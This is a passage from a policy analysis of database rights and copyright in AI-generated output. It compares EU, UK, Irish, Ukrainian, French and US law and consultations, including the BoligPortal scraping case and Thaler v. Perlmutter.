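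The 2018 evaluation extended the count and found that European entries rose sharply from 2004 to 2008 and fell again from 2011. In 2013 the directory listed 4,684 European databases and 14,604 American ones, about one to three, much as in 2004. The Commission again found no proof that the right had increased production, though it advised caution because the evidence was so limited.

These figures show that a database industry doesn't need such a right to grow large. The American industry had none and grew to three times the size of Europe's, relying on contracts and technical barriers such as passwords. The figures also make it unlikely that the right caused a boom in Europe large enough to close the gap.

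The counts can't show that the right had no effect. The 1998 count is a poor baseline because the directive was already two years old and only some member states had implemented it. The directive also changed the law in opposite directions. A French directory publisher gained a right, whereas British firms that compiled new databases by labour alone lost a long copyright and received 15 years of protection instead. Combining the two countries' figures may hide both effects. Comparing countries that gained protection with those that already had it would be more informative.

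The timing is no more conclusive. The decline after 2001 came just as most member states had implemented the directive, and the growth after 2004 coincided with the judgment that narrowed the right. Both seem to count against the right, the growth more strongly, but the 2018 evaluation associates the growth with publishers moving their databases online, which they might have done under any rule. Comparison with the United States helps to rule out causes that affected both economies equally, such as a worldwide slump, but not differences in language, investment or the size of the home market. The directory also counts each database as one entry, whatever its size, so a merger of two databases looks like a decline.

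### The publishers' reply

European publishers told the Commission in 2005 that the database right was crucial to their continued success. Most companies in the survey said it had brought legal certainty, lowered the cost of protecting databases and created business opportunities. In 2017 database owners stressed that they could use the right against people who copy from a website without having agreed to a contract. About half of the owners in the public consultation thought the right encouraged investment in data processing or the production of databases.

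They may be right that production would have fallen further without it. But a company can value an exclusive right that did not influence its decisions, as the seller of the generated picture would have. Whether the right changed what owners did is a better test. In a separate survey for the 2018 evaluation, most owners said that it had not influenced their decisions to invest in collecting data, setting up a database or checking its contents.

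This survey reached companies that make databases, many of which would have made them under any law, but it could not reach firms that were never founded because protection was too weak. It was also small, with 171 respondents, of whom 105 were database makers or users. It is still the most direct evidence available on the incentive effect, and it suggests that the effect is not strong.

There is also little evidence of harm. The 2018 evaluation found no significant interference with competition and attributed this largely to the horseracing judgment. But researchers complained that the exceptions were too narrow, and some public authorities used the right to withhold information. In France, local authorities relied on it to refuse genealogical data to a website until the highest administrative court ruled against them in 2017.

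Later work has not overturned this picture. The consultants' 2022 study received few replies and concluded that many companies hardly knew the right existed. *Public Biological Databases and the Sui Generis Database Right* (Bernier, Busse and Bubela, 2023) argues that the courts' restrictive reading leaves scientists room to reuse biological databases. If so, the right has done limited damage partly because judges have interpreted it narrowly, and a broader version might do more harm.

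### BoligPortal v ReData

A recent Danish dispute shows how the right can help a database owner. ReData, which sells information about the property market, automatically collected data from BoligPortal's rental housing website and offered it to business customers. According to Hogan Lovells' *BoligPortal A/S v. ReData A/S*, BoligPortal proved this by planting fake data on its own pages.

In October 2025, Denmark's Maritime and Commercial High Court held that the database right protected BoligPortal's site and that ReData had extracted and used a substantial part of it (BDK Advokati's *BoligPortal v. ReData*). The court ordered ReData to stop collecting and using the data, but refused at that preliminary stage to order it to delete the data. Without the database right, BoligPortal would have had a harder case, because a list of flats and rents is unlikely to count as a work under copyright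 law. The court also found a breach of Danish rules on good marketing practice, which gave BoligPortal a second argument.

Since 2019, EU law has let anyone with lawful access copy works and databases for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, unless the owner has opted out. For online material, the opt-out must be machine-readable. BoligPortal had put its opt-out in its website's privacy policy, and the first court accepted this, according to *Rental website may block data scraping through online notice, Danish court says* (Preiss, 2025). Less than seven months later, on 12 May 2026, the Eastern High Court disagreed and lifted the injunction. Hogan Lovells' *BoligPortal A/S v. ReData A/S (Danish Eastern High Court)* explains that a machine must be able to interpret the opt-out as well as capture it, so that the usual scraping programs recognise it and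 leave the content alone. A further appeal is pending.

The owner of a picture library would face the same problem. However much the library had spent on captions, a competitor could rely on the text and data mining exception to scrape it if the library had not properly expressed its objection.

### A right that outlived its evaluations

After finding no proven benefit in 2005, the Commission listed four options: repeal the directive, withdraw only the database right, amend it, or leave everything as it was. It expected the database industry to put up considerable resistance to repeal. Repeal might also have led member states to go back to protecting databases under different national rules, undoing the harmonisation, which was the part of the directive that had worked.

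EBLIDA (2006), an association of European libraries, called for the database right to be repealed or substantially changed. Creative Commons, the organisation behind the free licences, also demanded its repeal in *The European Commission should repeal extra rights for databases*. Many users at the 2017 stakeholder workshop agreed. In 2018 the Commission nevertheless considered even limited reform "largely disproportionate", since the right caused few problems. The 2022 study considered repeal but dropped it before comparing the remaining options in detail.

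Database owners had a lot to lose and said so, while the burden on users was spread among many people who had hardly heard of the database right. A finding of "no proven impact" also favours keeping the existing law. If legislators had known in 1996 what the Commission reported in 2005, they would have had little reason to create the right, but by 2005 companies had built businesses around it. The Data Act could remove part of the right more easily because few manufacturers had yet come to depend on a right in sensor data.

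The directive called for a Commission report on the database right every three years, but the Commission has published two evaluations in three decades. The drafters could instead have made the right expire unless legislators voted to renew it, which would have required its owners to show that it worked.

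## The British and Irish rule on computer-generated works

The EU database right covers collections, but since 1989 British law has also protected single texts and pictures that no human created. Under section 9(3) of the United Kingdom's *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, the author of a computer-generated literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work is whoever makes "the arrangements necessary for the creation" of it. A work is computer-generated if a computer produces it "in circumstances such that there is no human author".

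Copyright in such a work lasts 50 years from the end of the year in which it was made, so a picture generated in 2026 is protected until the end of 2076. That is 70 years less than the protection for the illustrator's drawing from the same year in the earlier example. The Act also withholds the main moral rights. The owner of a generated picture can sue someone who copies it, but can't insist on being credited or object to a distorted version because it harms his reputation.

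### What Parliament expected

Lord Young of Graffham, the trade secretary, told the House of Lords in 1987 that no other copyright legislation in the world had tried to deal specifically with artificial intelligence. He wanted people to be able to invest in AI systems "with confidence". According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the rule was also meant for weather maps, statistical data and the output of expert systems, which are programs that apply rules supplied by specialists. These were valuable, but it was unclear whether copyright covered them.

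A weather service that paid for a forecasting program would typically have sold the maps itself, so copyright in the maps helped pay for the program. With generative AI, one company builds the model and somebody else uses the pictures. The UK Government (2024) therefore thought the rule was unlikely to encourage developers, since their users would probably own any copyright in the output. The 2026 report adds that output is no longer difficult or expensive to produce, and that the database right probably now covers compilations of weather data.

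### Originality without an author

Goold (2021), in *The Curious Case of Computer-Generated Works*, asks how section 9(3) fits with the requirement of originality and what justifies it. The first question was easier to answer in 1988, when British judges still looked for labour, skill and judgement, and one could argue that the people who programmed and ran the computer had supplied them. The United Kingdom later adopted the EU test, which requires a work to be its author's own intellectual creation, and kept it after leaving the Union. The Court of Appeal applied it in 2023 in THJ Systems v Sheridan. Section 9(3) covers only original works, so computer-generated works must now meet that test.

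If the man with the three logos had sued in London instead of Munich, and his 1,700-character prompt had put enough of his creative choices into the envelope logo, he would have been its human author and section 9(3) would not have applied. If the prompt had not done so, the logo would not have been original, and he would have had no copyright, even under section 9(3). Read strictly, the section protects nothing, because a work cannot be original without a human author.

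The government doubts that a court would go that far, because Parliament clearly intended the section to have some effect. But to give it effect, a court would need another test of originality for machine-made works, and neither the Act nor the case law contains one. In 2024 the government suggested that Parliament could either drop the originality requirement for these works, as it has for sound recordings, or treat an output as original if an identical work made by a human would be original.

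The second repair would give copyright to almost every generated work. People get copyright for fairly modest choices, so nearly any generated picture of a lighthouse would qualify if a judge had to imagine that someone had painted it. The judge would also have to credit this imaginary painter with choices that nobody made.

### Who makes the arrangements

The best-known case on section 9(3) is *Nova Productions Ltd v Mazooma Games Ltd & Ors*, in which Mr Justice Kitchin (2006) had to decide whether two coin-operated pool games infringed copyright in a third, Pocket Money. David Jones, a director of Nova, had designed Pocket Money and written its software. He had drawn the table, the balls and the cue as separate images, with the cue in many positions. During play, the program selected from these images and layered them to make each frame on the screen.

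Kitchin held that the frames were artistic works, created either by Jones or by his program. If the program had created them, Jones had made the necessary arrangements, because he had devised the look of the elements and the rules for combining them, and had written the code. The player also influenced each frame by turning a knob to move the cue and timing a button press to set the power of the shot. But Kitchin held that the player was not an author, because "all he has done is to play the game", without contributing any artistic skill or labour or making any of the necessary arrangements.

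The case is weaker authority than its fame suggests. Jones had drawn everything that appeared in the frames, so he might have been their author in the ordinary way, and Kitchin did not have to decide between that explanation and the rule on computer-generated works. The judgment also came three years before Infopaq, when the conflict with the EU originality test had not yet arisen. Jacob (2006), giving a later Court of Appeal ruling in the same dispute, noted that Kitchin had rejected all of Nova's claims, so the finding about who authored the frames did not benefit Nova.

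The rule is also hard to apply to an image generator. The developer of a general-purpose model wrote the software, as Jones did, but Jones also decided what the pool table looked like, and the developer does not decide what a particular picture of a lighthouse looks like. The user operates someone else's program, as the player did, but wants a picture and describes it, whereas the player wanted to pot a ball. In 2024 the government thought the author would usually be the person who enters the prompt, which is sensible when one person uses a general-purpose tool for their own purposes.

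Businesses often use AI in more complicated ways. Suppose a furniture shop subscribes to a start-up's app, and an employee types "oak table in a sunny kitchen". The app adds 300 words about lens, light and style and sends the full prompt to another company's model. The employee typed the request, the shop paid for the app, and the start-up supplied most of the prompt. A company can be a "person" under the Act, so any of the three might claim to have made the arrangements.

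The law on film and sound recordings offers some guidance because it identifies producers in much the same way. The UK Intellectual Property Office's 2021 consultation paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*, mentions this similarity and calls the wording reasonably clear. A film producer organises the production and usually finds the money, but does not have to operate the camera. By that comparison, the shop has a better claim than its employee. Contracts will often settle the matter between the shop and its suppliers, and OpenAI told the government that it does not claim copyright in its models' output. But if the contract with the start-up does not address this, someone the shop sues for copying can argue that the shop is not the author.

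Autonomous agents make the question even harder. The law firm Proskauer criticises the 2026 report for not explaining who owns what an agent produces without meaningful human direction. If a company tells an agent to increase its sales and the agent decides to make 200 advertisements, the company is the obvious candidate for ownership, but its contribution to any one advertisement is remote.

Judges have had few chances to answer these questions. The 2026 report found no case law on what would count as an original but wholly machine-made work. India, New Zealand, Hong Kong and Singapore have similar rules, which the report also describes as largely untested.

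### From keeping the rule to proposing its removal

The British government has reviewed section 9(3) twice since 2021. The first consultation, from October 2021 to January 2022, was on whether to keep the rule, abolish it, or replace it with a narrower or shorter right. The UK Intellectual Property Office mentioned five years as a possible term and wanted the right to last no longer than needed to encourage production. It set out both sides of the incentive argument and admitted it did not know how much businesses relied on the rule.

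The consultation, which also covered patents and text and data mining, drew 88 written submissions. According to JD Supra, most respondents thought that few people used the protection. Some said they did use it, but none gave specific evidence. In June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the government decided to leave the protection unchanged. The UK Intellectual Property Office's *Artificial Intelligence and IP* explains that there was no evidence of harm, that AI use was at an early stage, and that a change might have unintended consequences.

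The second consultation ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. The options were to keep, clarify or remove the rule, and this time the UK government preferred to remove it unless respondents produced enough evidence of its benefits. The government reasoned that money and recognition do not motivate an AI model but might motivate its users, and that the rule could raise productivity if owning the results made businesses more willing to adopt AI. But it knew of no evidence that people used AI more in countries with such a rule than in countries without one.

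The government published its findings on 18 March 2026. It had received 11,520 responses on AI and copyright, fewer than half of which dealt with computer-generated works. Of the online respondents who answered on this issue, 78% opposed keeping the current protection. Many feared that AI-generated content would flood the market and compete with human work. The 78% figure is a poor measure of the rule's effects, because most responses came from rightholders and the creative industries, and many repeated template letters.

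The answers from AI companies are more informative because, if the incentive argument is right, removing the rule would hurt them or their customers. Few of these companies discussed the rule in detail, and some, including OpenAI, expected that its removal would not affect them. A very small number of respondents warned that AI systems would be less attractive if users could not protect what they made.

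One result seems to favour the rule. About a third of respondents answered a question about how removing it would affect their own organisation, and 41% of those expected a negative effect. Their most common explanation was that removal would cause confusion and that reform might be better, which is a concern about legal uncertainty rather than lost investment. Most of the figures respondents gave were estimates. One respondent from the creative technology sector supposed that AI might account for 20% to 30% of output in games or publishing and predicted a loss of licensing income. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology replied that this could include AI-assisted works, which would keep their copyright anyway.

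Other respondents proposed a term of two to ten years, or a share of the rights for creators whose works developers had used for training. The government adopted neither idea. It found minimal evidence that anyone actively uses the protection or that it materially affects creativity or innovation. It proposed to remove the protection while continuing to monitor its use. Removal would mainly affect text and images. AI-generated music and video could still be protected as sound recordings and films, as a recording of birdsong is.

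In 2022 the government kept the rule because nobody had shown that it did harm, then in 2026 proposed removing it because nobody had shown a benefit from it. The new conclusion came mainly from a change in the burden of proof rather than from new evidence. Requiring evidence of a benefit suits an exclusive right better, because such a right restricts everyone except its owner.

Removing the rule requires legislation, which Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright and AI* describes as likely but deferred. On 13 October 2026 Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the parliamentary committee on culture and media, wrote to the minister for creative industries that the government had yet to set out what regulatory action it would take on AI. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she also asks which minister is now responsible for the subject. She discusses labelling, licensing and digital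 replicas of performers, but not computer-generated works. The rule appears to be a low priority even for politicians who follow the subject closely.

### Ireland's rule inside the EU

Ireland adopted almost the same wording in its Copyright and Related Rights Act 2000, but with a longer term of 70 years from when the work lawfully reaches the public. The Free Software Foundation Europe's guide *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026) treats the two countries as outliers on authorship. Ireland has to apply the EU test of originality, but the British Parliament may define originality as it likes within the limits of international treaties.

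The Irish rule probably can't create copyright under that test. Irish courts must interpret national law in line with EU directives as far as its wording allows, and the Irish Act, like the British one, protects only original works of this kind. A Dublin judge could therefore dismiss a claim over a generated logo because the logo would not be anyone's own intellectual creation. The authorship rule would remain in force but would not apply to any work. The conflict is plainer for software, because the EU directive on computer programs defines the author as a natural person.

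EU law expressly permits member states to protect simple photographs with a related right, as Germany and Italy do. An Irish claimant could reply that this shows a member state may protect more than EU copyright requires, but the Irish rule is different because it makes the arranger an author and gives him copyright. Ireland could try to turn the rule into a separate right outside copyright, as Ukraine has done for AI output, but a judge could hardly do that by interpretation.

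After the Munich judgment, Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry and a member of Ireland's AI Advisory Council, called for Ireland to bring its law into line with the rest of the EU before the question reaches a court. *Ireland at odds with EU on copyright and AI*, in Irish Legal News, reports that he found the judgment unsurprising because EU copyright is "deeply anthropocentric". Until the legislature or a court acts, a business in Dublin may believe that it owns 70 years of copyright in its generated pictures, and may discover only when it sues that it has no copyright in them.

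### Investment, harm and the lack of evidence

The United States and China both attract more investment in AI than the United Kingdom, and neither has a rule like section 9(3). A large AI industry can evidently exist without a statutory right in machine-made output. The comparison can't show whether such a right helps, because both economies are much bigger than Britain's and users in some Chinese cases, such as Li v Liu, have won copyright without any special rule.

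The comparison also leaves out the fact that British copyright governs copying in Britain, wherever the owner is based. An American company can in principle rely on section 9(3) against a copier in Manchester, but a British company can't use it against one in Chicago. The rule therefore gives AI businesses little reason to move to Britain, and it protects only a small part of a worldwide market. In the earlier example, the exclusive right was worth €520 to the seller of the generated illustration. If one in twenty of his customers is British, section 9(3) secures about €26 of that.

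Harm is equally hard to find. The flood of AI-generated content that respondents feared has also reached countries without such a rule, so section 9(3) can't be its main cause. Some people may have paid for a generated picture, or done without it, because they thought somebody owned it, but no survey has counted them.

The small number of court cases is weak evidence for either side. Copyright arises without registration, so nobody knows how many works the section covers, and a dispute that ends when the owner sends the copier a letter never appears in the law reports. Someone who sues over a generated picture also has good reason to claim to be its ordinary author, since that would give him a longer term and moral rights and avoid the puzzle about originality. Some disputes that belong under section 9(3) may therefore look like ordinary copyright cases.

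For most of its history, the rule also had little to protect. Until about 2022, computers generated few pictures or stories that other people would have wanted to copy, so the first three decades are almost no guide to a market in which anyone can generate thousands. The later years are hard to interpret too, because of the uncertainty over originality. A lawyer who can't tell a client whether its output qualifies is unlikely to recommend spending £1 million in reliance on section 9(3), so a clear right might have more effect, good or bad, than this one has had.

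The replies to the consultations are better evidence of how much businesses rely on the rule than the lack of cases. The government asked twice in four years who relied on it, and the second time said it would prefer to remove the rule if nobody made a good case for keeping it. A company whose investment depended on section 9(3) had a strong reason to submit its accounts. European database owners defended their right when the Commission questioned it in 2005, and they kept it without proof that it worked. Hardly anyone has defended the British rule in this way, probably because few businesses depend on it.

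## A new right for AI output: adopted in Ukraine, rejected in the EU

In June 2022 the British government kept its rule on computer-generated works because it had no evidence of harm. Six months later, Ukraine created a new right for machine-made output. Its new copyright law, adopted on 1 December 2022, entered into force on 1 January 2023, according to its notification to the WTO (2023). *Ukrainian IP Office registers works incorporating AI-generated content* (2024), a post on the intellectual property blog The IPKat, describes the reform as mainly an attempt to bring Ukrainian copyright into line with EU law. The new right departed from that aim, since the EU has nothing like it.

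### What the Ukrainian law grants

Ukraine's law *On Copyright and Related Rights* defines an author as a natural person who created a work through creative activity. Article 33 adds a sui generis right for "non-original" objects that a computer program generates without a person's direct participation. Such an object must also differ from existing similar objects.

Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier (2026) describe the terms of the right in *Rapport de mission relatif au statut des productions de l'intelligence artificielle*, a report for the CSPLA, a council that advises France's culture minister on copyright. The right arises as soon as the program generates the object and lasts 25 years from the following 1 January, half as long as protection under the British rule. For a picture generated in 2026, it would run until the end of 2051. The holder can license the right, sell it and sue infringers,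 but has no moral rights.

Article 33 does not apply if a person created the object using a computer as a tool, because the result can then be an ordinary work. A Ukrainian judge may therefore have to make the same distinction as the court in Munich. In Ukraine, however, a claimant who made too few creative choices for copyright may still have 25 years of protection.

The law names the program's authors, their successors and its lawful users as possible holders of the right. *Sui Generis*, from AIPPI, an international association of intellectual property specialists, also lists licensees and whoever holds the economic rights in the software. Suppose a designer in Lviv generates a picture of a lighthouse with a subscription to an image generator. She qualifies as a lawful user, and the developer is also a possible holder. If the subscription contract does not specify who owns the picture,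 both could claim it. Chambers, a publisher of legal guides, warns Ukrainian businesses against assuming that they own an output because they wrote the prompt.

The right also depends on respecting other people's rights in any protected works used to generate the object. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier ask how anyone could prove that a model had used a particular work, and whether a right with this condition is worth anything when developers train models on millions of works. If "used" includes training, a copyist could attack almost any claim by pointing to the training data. The condition would be workable if it covered only material the user supplied, such as the dog photo in the Düsseldorf case.

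### A right without an investment

In *Artificial Intelligence and Sui Generis Right*, Mayidanyk compared the Ukrainian draft with the EU database right. She treats the protection of investment as the only possible justification for such a right. Yet Article 33 does not require the holder to show any investment, and a picture that cost 5 cents gets the same 25 years of protection as one that cost €5,000.

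The same law protects non-original databases for only 15 years, according to Petosevic's *Ukraine Adopts New Copyright Law*. A publisher in Kyiv could therefore protect an AI-generated cover picture for ten years longer than a catalogue that took its staff a year to compile. If the purpose is to let people recover what they spent, the catalogue should probably get the longer term.

The IPKat reports that Ukraine's intellectual property office has registered several works with AI-generated content under the new right, including a children's book and a poetry book with AI-generated illustrations. The registrations show that some people wanted the protection, but not whether it led to more works, because a publisher may register a book that it would have published anyway. Comparing Ukrainian publishing before and after 2023 would reveal little about this effect, because the right took effect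 ten months into Russia's full-scale invasion.

Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier found no equivalent right in any other country. The closest example they mention is a 2025 Arkansas statute, which gives ownership of generated content to the person who supplied the input, as long as the content does not infringe existing rights. The statute does not specify what that ownership includes or how long it lasts.

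### The difficulty of designing a narrower right

The legal scholars Martin Senftleben and Laurens Buijtelaar have proposed a related right based on the incentive argument. Such a right would not change the definition of an author. Legislators could set stricter conditions than Ukraine did, for example by requiring an investment, as the database right does.

A suitable threshold for that investment is hard to find. Suppose the law required €4,000, the amount that satisfied Germany's Federal Court of Justice for a database. The seller in the earlier example who spent €301 on 20 pictures and had one success would not qualify, although a right could change a decision like his. The firm that spent €15,000 on a stockpile of 300,000 pictures would easily qualify if the law counted its total spending. If the law counted the spending on each picture separately, it would exclude the firm and nearly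 every other seller of generated pictures. A €3 million film would pass either test, but existing rights already cover most such films.

A short term of protection would be easier to apply than a threshold, and sellers who earn most of their money in the first year would lose little. But the protection would still go to people who would have generated their pictures anyway.

### The member states' replies

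In June 2024, Hungary was about to take over the presidency of the Council, where EU governments meet, and sent the member states a questionnaire on generative AI and copyright. Twenty of the 27 replied in writing. Hungary's summary, the Council of the European Union's *Policy questionnaire on the relationship between generative Artificial Intelligence and copyright* (2024), reports that the states agreed that AI-generated content needed no new form of protection, such as a sui generis right.

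The detailed answers varied more. Most states rejected a new right, but one wanted a careful assessment because it can be very difficult to measure how much a human contributed. A few thought any protection for AI-created works should have a shorter term. One suggested looking first at existing law, such as the rules against anti-competitive practices, and another recommended watching developments in Ukraine. Hungary reported no government that wanted a new right immediately, although a few interest groups wanted one.

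The questionnaire also asked whether the incentive argument was less relevant to AI-assisted works. Most states said no, because creators need the same protection whatever tools they use. One disagreed, arguing that exclusive rights are meant to encourage human creativity and that AI can produce large amounts of content with very little human help. These answers concern people who create with AI, not firms that pay for output without making creative choices. The governments' rejection of a new right is good evidence of their political position, but they gave no data on what such firms would do.

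### Parliament's resolution and the Commission's reply

In October 2020, the European Parliament had been more open to the incentive argument. In a resolution on intellectual property and AI, it doubted that works produced autonomously by machines could have copyright, because originality is linked to a natural person. But it wanted protection for technical creations generated by AI, to encourage investment in them.

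The European Parliament took a firmer position on 10 March 2026, when it adopted its resolution on copyright and generative AI by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. In paragraph 25, Parliament insists that fully AI-generated content that does not meet the criteria for copyright should remain ineligible for it. This does not change which content is eligible, since content that fails the criteria is ineligible by definition.

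The same paragraph also calls for the public domain status of such content to be "clearly determined", which could change the law. Someone who generates a song may currently hold the record producer's right in the file, even though the song has no author. To put the song fully in the public domain, legislators would have to remove that right. Paragraph 25 does not mention related rights, so it is unclear whether Parliament wanted the producer's right removed.

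Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier recommend excluding purely AI-generated content from the rights of record producers, film producers, broadcasters and database makers, because legislators designed those rights for people who bring human creations to market. This reasoning fits record companies better than database makers, whose right has never depended on human creativity.

Parliament also worries that inconsistent rules around the world may encourage companies to exploit the differences and may weaken the EU's creative and AI industries. The danger from the Ukrainian right seems small because, like the British rule, it applies only to copying within its own country.

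The resolution is not binding. Parliament can ask for legislation, but the Commission proposes it. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* answers groups of paragraphs under separate headings, none of which covers paragraph 25. The Commission may have seen nothing to answer in the first half of that paragraph, where Parliament asks for no change, but it also ignored the request to clarify public domain status.

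The Commission said it was preparing a review of the 2019 copyright directive. It plans to examine the exceptions for text and data mining and to consider whether creators need further measures because of AI. It also announced a study on AI-generated content, meant to help detect and remove infringing output rather than to decide who owns non-infringing output. None of these plans includes a new right for AI output. The EU's intellectual property office, EUIPO, has left the subject more open, saying that further reflection may be needed.

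### Italy and France

Italy's Law 132 of September 2025 amended the copyright statute to specify that protected works must be of human origin, and that works made with the help of AI qualify if they result from the author's intellectual effort. Italian judges already had to apply the EU originality test, so the amendment mostly confirms the existing rule. Still, businesses in Italy can now find the rule in the statute, while Irish businesses may learn it only in court.

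France has not legislated. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier presented their report to the CSPLA on 9 July 2026, after a consultation that drew more than thirty responses. The report reflects only their own views. They conclude that AI-generated output belongs in the public domain from the moment it is generated, and they consider three alternatives.

The first is a special form of copyright, like the one for software. The EU protected computer programs because they cost a great deal to develop and much less to copy. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier know of no study showing that users of generative AI bear costs that justify protection. They also point out that a program must still be its author's own intellectual creation, which purely AI-generated output cannot be.

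The second is a sui generis right, like Ukraine's or the database right. They reject it because the user makes no substantial investment. If someone did invest that much human effort, they argue, ordinary copyright might well protect the result as a work.

This last step does not always follow, because a firm that generates thousands of variants and keeps the most popular one may invest a lot without making creative choices. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier may still be correct to oppose a new right, because they found no evidence that such firms need one.

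The third alternative is a "paid public domain", an idea that Victor Hugo supported for the works of dead authors. Anyone could use AI-generated content without permission, but whoever distributed it to the public would pay a flat fee into a fund for human creators. Some venues reportedly already refuse to pay the usual fees for background music because they play only AI-generated tracks. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier would use the fee to make AI content less attractive, not to compensate artists for AI training on their work.

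A small fee would not achieve this for the lighthouse picture. A €20 fee would raise the blogger's cost of generating one from €15.05 to €35.05, while the illustrator still charged €400. The fee would have to be about €385 to remove the difference, and the blogger could then avoid it by claiming that he drew the picture himself. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier recognise that the scheme would rely largely on people's honesty, because nothing obliges them to reveal that they used AI. They regard the scheme as an idea for the future.

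They suggest a practical way to handle the problem of proof under existing law. Anyone who challenges a claimant's copyright would first have to produce concrete signs that an AI system made the object without decisive human input. Only then would the claimant have to show which creative choices were his. They cite a Frankfurt court that rejected such a challenge in December 2025 because it rested only on an abstract probability. Their approach would spare illustrators from having to prove human authorship whenever they sue, but it would do little to expose someone who signs a generated picture as his own drawing.

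A report by members of France's National Assembly proposes that authors declare how they used AI and lose their copyright if the declaration is false. This penalty would reduce the gain from lying. But Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier warn that making copyright depend on the declaration would conflict with the Berne Convention.

### The American inquiry

The U.S. Copyright Office held the fullest public inquiry into the incentive argument. It invited comments in August 2023 and received more than 10,000, about half of which addressed whether copyright can protect AI output. The vast majority of commenters thought existing law was adequate and that copyright should not protect material generated wholly by AI.

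Supporters of protection expected it to lead to more works for the public. Some preferred a right separate from copyright, with its own rules on ownership and length of protection. The advocacy group Public Knowledge thought such a right might make registration cheaper and faster and require less documentation of which parts came from AI.

Some commenters feared foreign competition. The Knot Worldwide, a wedding-planning company, warned that the United States might fall behind in developing generative AI if creators and scientists could not profit from its output. Another commenter predicted that production would move to countries with more favourable rules, and that cheap foreign content in the public domain would displace American artists. But protecting American AI output would not keep the foreign content out, and an illustrator would face the same problem whether her cheap competitor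 was in Ohio or abroad. The Office replied that countries' laws had not yet diverged much and that it was bound by the American Constitution in any case.

Others argued that protection would help people with disabilities create. The Office agreed that they should be able to use AI but saw no need for a new right. It had registered a recording by country singer Randy Travis, who has had limited speech since a stroke. Another singer, James Dupré, performed the song, and a model built from Travis's earlier recordings converted the performance into Travis's voice while keeping Dupré's phrasing and timing. People had supplied the expression, so the recording qualified under existing law.

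Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub warned that companies may use AI tools less if they cannot be sure that they own what they make with them. The Office answered that using AI to assist a human author does not affect copyright, and that a statute could not draw a much clearer line because protection depends on how each work was made.

### What the opponents argued

Google and many others told the Office that an AI system needs no incentive, but the people who pay for it might. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, said that very little innovation in generative AI, if any, came from the hope of copyright in the models' output. Its statement carries some weight because AI companies might have expected to gain if copyright made that output more valuable. However, the statement is only evidence about the incentive to build models, and doesn't show whether people who sell AI-generated pictures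 need copyright.

A group of commenters led by the legal scholar Xiyin Tang argued that people who use AI to produce works can compete with imitators without legal protection, because AI reduces both the fixed cost of a work and the cost of each copy to effectively zero. This holds for the seller who needs only four sales to break even, but not for the one who succeeds with only one picture in 20.

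Groups that represent copyright owners feared that AI content would harm human authors. The Copyright Alliance told the Office that the volume and speed of AI production could destroy the markets for much human work if policymakers encouraged it. The Authors Guild thought equal protection for AI content would give its producers an unfair advantage. It was most worried about writers and artists with middling incomes.

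The Consumer Technology Association argued that special-purpose rights quickly become obsolete or create new uncertainty, citing the right the United States created for computer chip layouts in 1984. The Office was more cautious about this comparison, since Americans have made limited use of the chip-layout right and generative AI is quite different.

### The Office's reasons

In January 2025, the Office concluded that nobody had made the case for additional protection. It acknowledged that Congress could create a sui generis right outside copyright but gave two main reasons against doing so.

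The first was that developers already had enough incentives. They could protect their software with patents, copyright and trade secrets, attract funding and profit from being first to market. The rapid spread of AI systems suggested that these incentives were sufficient. The second was that a flood of AI-generated content might crowd out human authors. If authors could no longer earn a living, they would produce fewer works, and the public might find it harder to discover good ones. The Office added that AI training reportedly relies on human work.

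These reasons are compatible, even though a right that added to the flood would be working as an incentive, because they concern different people. A right in output might do little for companies that build models and still persuade some of their customers to generate more. The Office's answer for those customers was therefore that society does not need the extra output, which is a judgement about value that the growth of the AI industry cannot prove.

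The Office did not try to estimate how many pictures or songs a new right would add, or how many human works they would displace, but it could fairly leave those estimates to the right's supporters.

### Thaler v. Perlmutter

American courts have since rejected the most direct way to claim copyright in a machine's output, which is to name the machine as the author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler had applied to register a picture, listing an AI system as its author. The Copyright Office refused because no human had created it, and in August 2023 a federal district court agreed in Thaler v. Perlmutter. An appeals court upheld the decision in March 2025. According to Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026.

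By declining to hear the case, the Supreme Court left the appeals ruling in place without endorsing its reasoning. The case also offers little guidance on people who claim to have shaped the output themselves, because Thaler presented the picture as the machine's own creation. Jason Allen, by contrast, says he is the author of his picture.

Thaler also relied on the American rule that treats an employer as the author of what its staff create. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier reject this comparison for European law because the rule presupposes that an employee has created something the employer can take over, and purely AI-generated output involves no human creation.

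### Whether a new right would make ownership clearer

COMMUNIA believes that legislators should create exclusive rights only if they are proportionate and supported by clear economic evidence, because such rights reduce the public domain for a long time. Europe kept its database right even after two evaluations found no proven benefit, which is a good argument for asking for evidence before creating a right. COMMUNIA repeated in its reply to the French consultation, *Submission to the CSPLA questionnaire on AI-generated outputs*, that it saw no social or economic justification for a new right.

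COMMUNIA also argues that a new right would not make the law clearer, since someone would still have to decide whether each output was a work or fell under the lesser right. The distinction matters when one form of protection lasts 25 years and the other lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, but it matters less in the first few years. With a right like Ukraine's, the Munich claimant might have stopped his acquaintance from using the logos without proving that he had made any creative choices, so such a right would make it easier for owners to sue over exact copies.

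Adopting the Ukrainian rule in the EU would make it harder for people to reuse pictures they find online. Now, if they know that an AI system generated a picture from a short prompt, they can usually assume that it has no copyright in the EU. Under that rule, they would have to find out when the system generated the picture and whether the user or the developer owned it, and then ask for permission.

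## AI-generated music: supply without copyright

Music streaming is a test of whether people supply AI output without copyright. A song generated from a short prompt has no copyright in the EU. If people supplied such songs only when copyright protected them, few would reach streaming services.

### From 10,000 tracks a day to 90,000

Deezer, a streaming service based in Paris, has counted AI-generated uploads since January 2025. Its software looks for traces, usually inaudible to people, that music generators such as Suno and Udio leave in the sound. The count covers only fully generated tracks, so it normally leaves out AI-assisted music, such as a band's recording with a generated string section.

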